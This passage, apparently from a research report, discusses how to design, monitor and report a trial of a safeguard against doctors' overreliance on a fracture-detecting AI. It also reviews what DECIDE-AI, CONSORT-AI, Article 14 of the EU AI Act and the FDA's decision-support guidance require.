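An independent safety board should see the results during the trial. At Penda, the board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend changing, suspending or ending the trial. The researchers had to report any serious adverse event within 48 hours of learning about it. They set no formal rule for stopping early if the AI proved effective, because it advised clinicians and did not treat patients itself.

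For the fracture trial, the board could suspend the step if it delays urgent treatment beyond an agreed limit, or if doctors using it miss clearly more fractures. The board needs a strict threshold for any claim of benefit, because testing for a difference five times during a trial and accepting P < 0.05 each time raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 14%. Stopping early for benefit would also end the comparison before anyone knows whether the effect lasts. Stopping early for futility makes more sense if even the most favourable plausible result would be too small to justify the doctors' time.

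In the Penda trial, clinicians and patients gave written consent. Research assistants told patients that an AI tool would be used to assist clinicians, but not which arm they were in, and only 322 of 10,913 eligible patients declined. Asking each patient would be much harder in a trial with nearly 100,000 X-rays. If the debiasing intervention adds only a few seconds and doctors remain free to decide, an ethics committee might accept waiting-room notices and a way to opt out instead of individual consent.

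If researchers say they are studying overreliance when asking for doctors' consent, they warn everyone, including the control group. They could instead say that the trial compares two ways of displaying AI results and records doctors' decisions, then explain the full purpose afterwards. They should also promise that managers will not see individual doctors' results, because people who feel watched may use the AI differently.

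The silent run needs an ethics review too. In the United States, this review can often be quick, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, but the ethics board must also consider whether the software counts as a medical device.

### What guidelines and regulators ask for

The main reporting guidelines for clinical AI, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, and current American guidance on decision support call for useful information from researchers and developers about how people use advice, but none requires proof that a safeguard against automation bias improves decisions.

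DECIDE-AI, Vasey and colleagues' guideline, is for small, early studies of AI in live care. It has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. Researchers should report how much people used the system, how often they agreed with it, why they didn't follow its advice when they disagreed, and whether they changed their minds because of it. They should also report users' training and learning curves, any changes to the AI during the study, and errors by the AI, its software or its users. A study could meet all these items without a comparison group, so following DECIDE-AI does not show that a safeguard works.

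Many researchers don't report this information. Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, examined 19 studies of AI for glaucoma. On average, the studies reported 84.7% of the general items but only 30.3% of the AI-specific ones, although several were published before the guideline. *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* found that studies reported a median of 21% of the AI items. None of the studies it reviewed reported whether the AI's recommendations, technical faults or users' mistakes had led to any errors.

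CONSORT-AI, a guideline for reporting randomized trials of AI interventions, adds 14 items to the general CONSORT checklist (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020, *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*). Under it, researchers should state which version of the algorithm they used, what skills its users needed and how people interacted with it, and should analyse cases in which it made errors. Researchers can define for themselves what counts as an error by the AI, so a team could follow the guideline by describing the AI's wrong answers without counting how often doctors accepted them.

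Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding the systems' limits, remaining aware of automation bias and being able to override the output. A regulator could ask for evidence that oversight is effective, but the article does not specify a test or an acceptable rate of overreliance.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU has postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI built into products under EU safety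 legislation apply from 2 August 2028. The original general date was 2 August 2026.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, explains which decision support software falls outside the legal definition of a device. Among other conditions, health professionals must be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendation itself. The FDA recommends providing plain-language information about how the software works, how well it performed in studies, and what is known and unknown about the patient. It does not consider the independent review condition met for urgent decisions, because professionals are unlikely to have time to do this review.

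The guidance defines automation bias and mentions both commission and omission errors, but it says only that developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases to check whether professionals can review the advice independently. Such a test could show that doctors can find and understand an explanation, without showing that they catch more of the AI's errors. The fracture AI would not qualify for this exclusion, because software that analyses medical images remains a device. The guidance doesn't cover what the FDA requires of devices, so the agency could still ask that AI's developer for evidence about how doctors use it.
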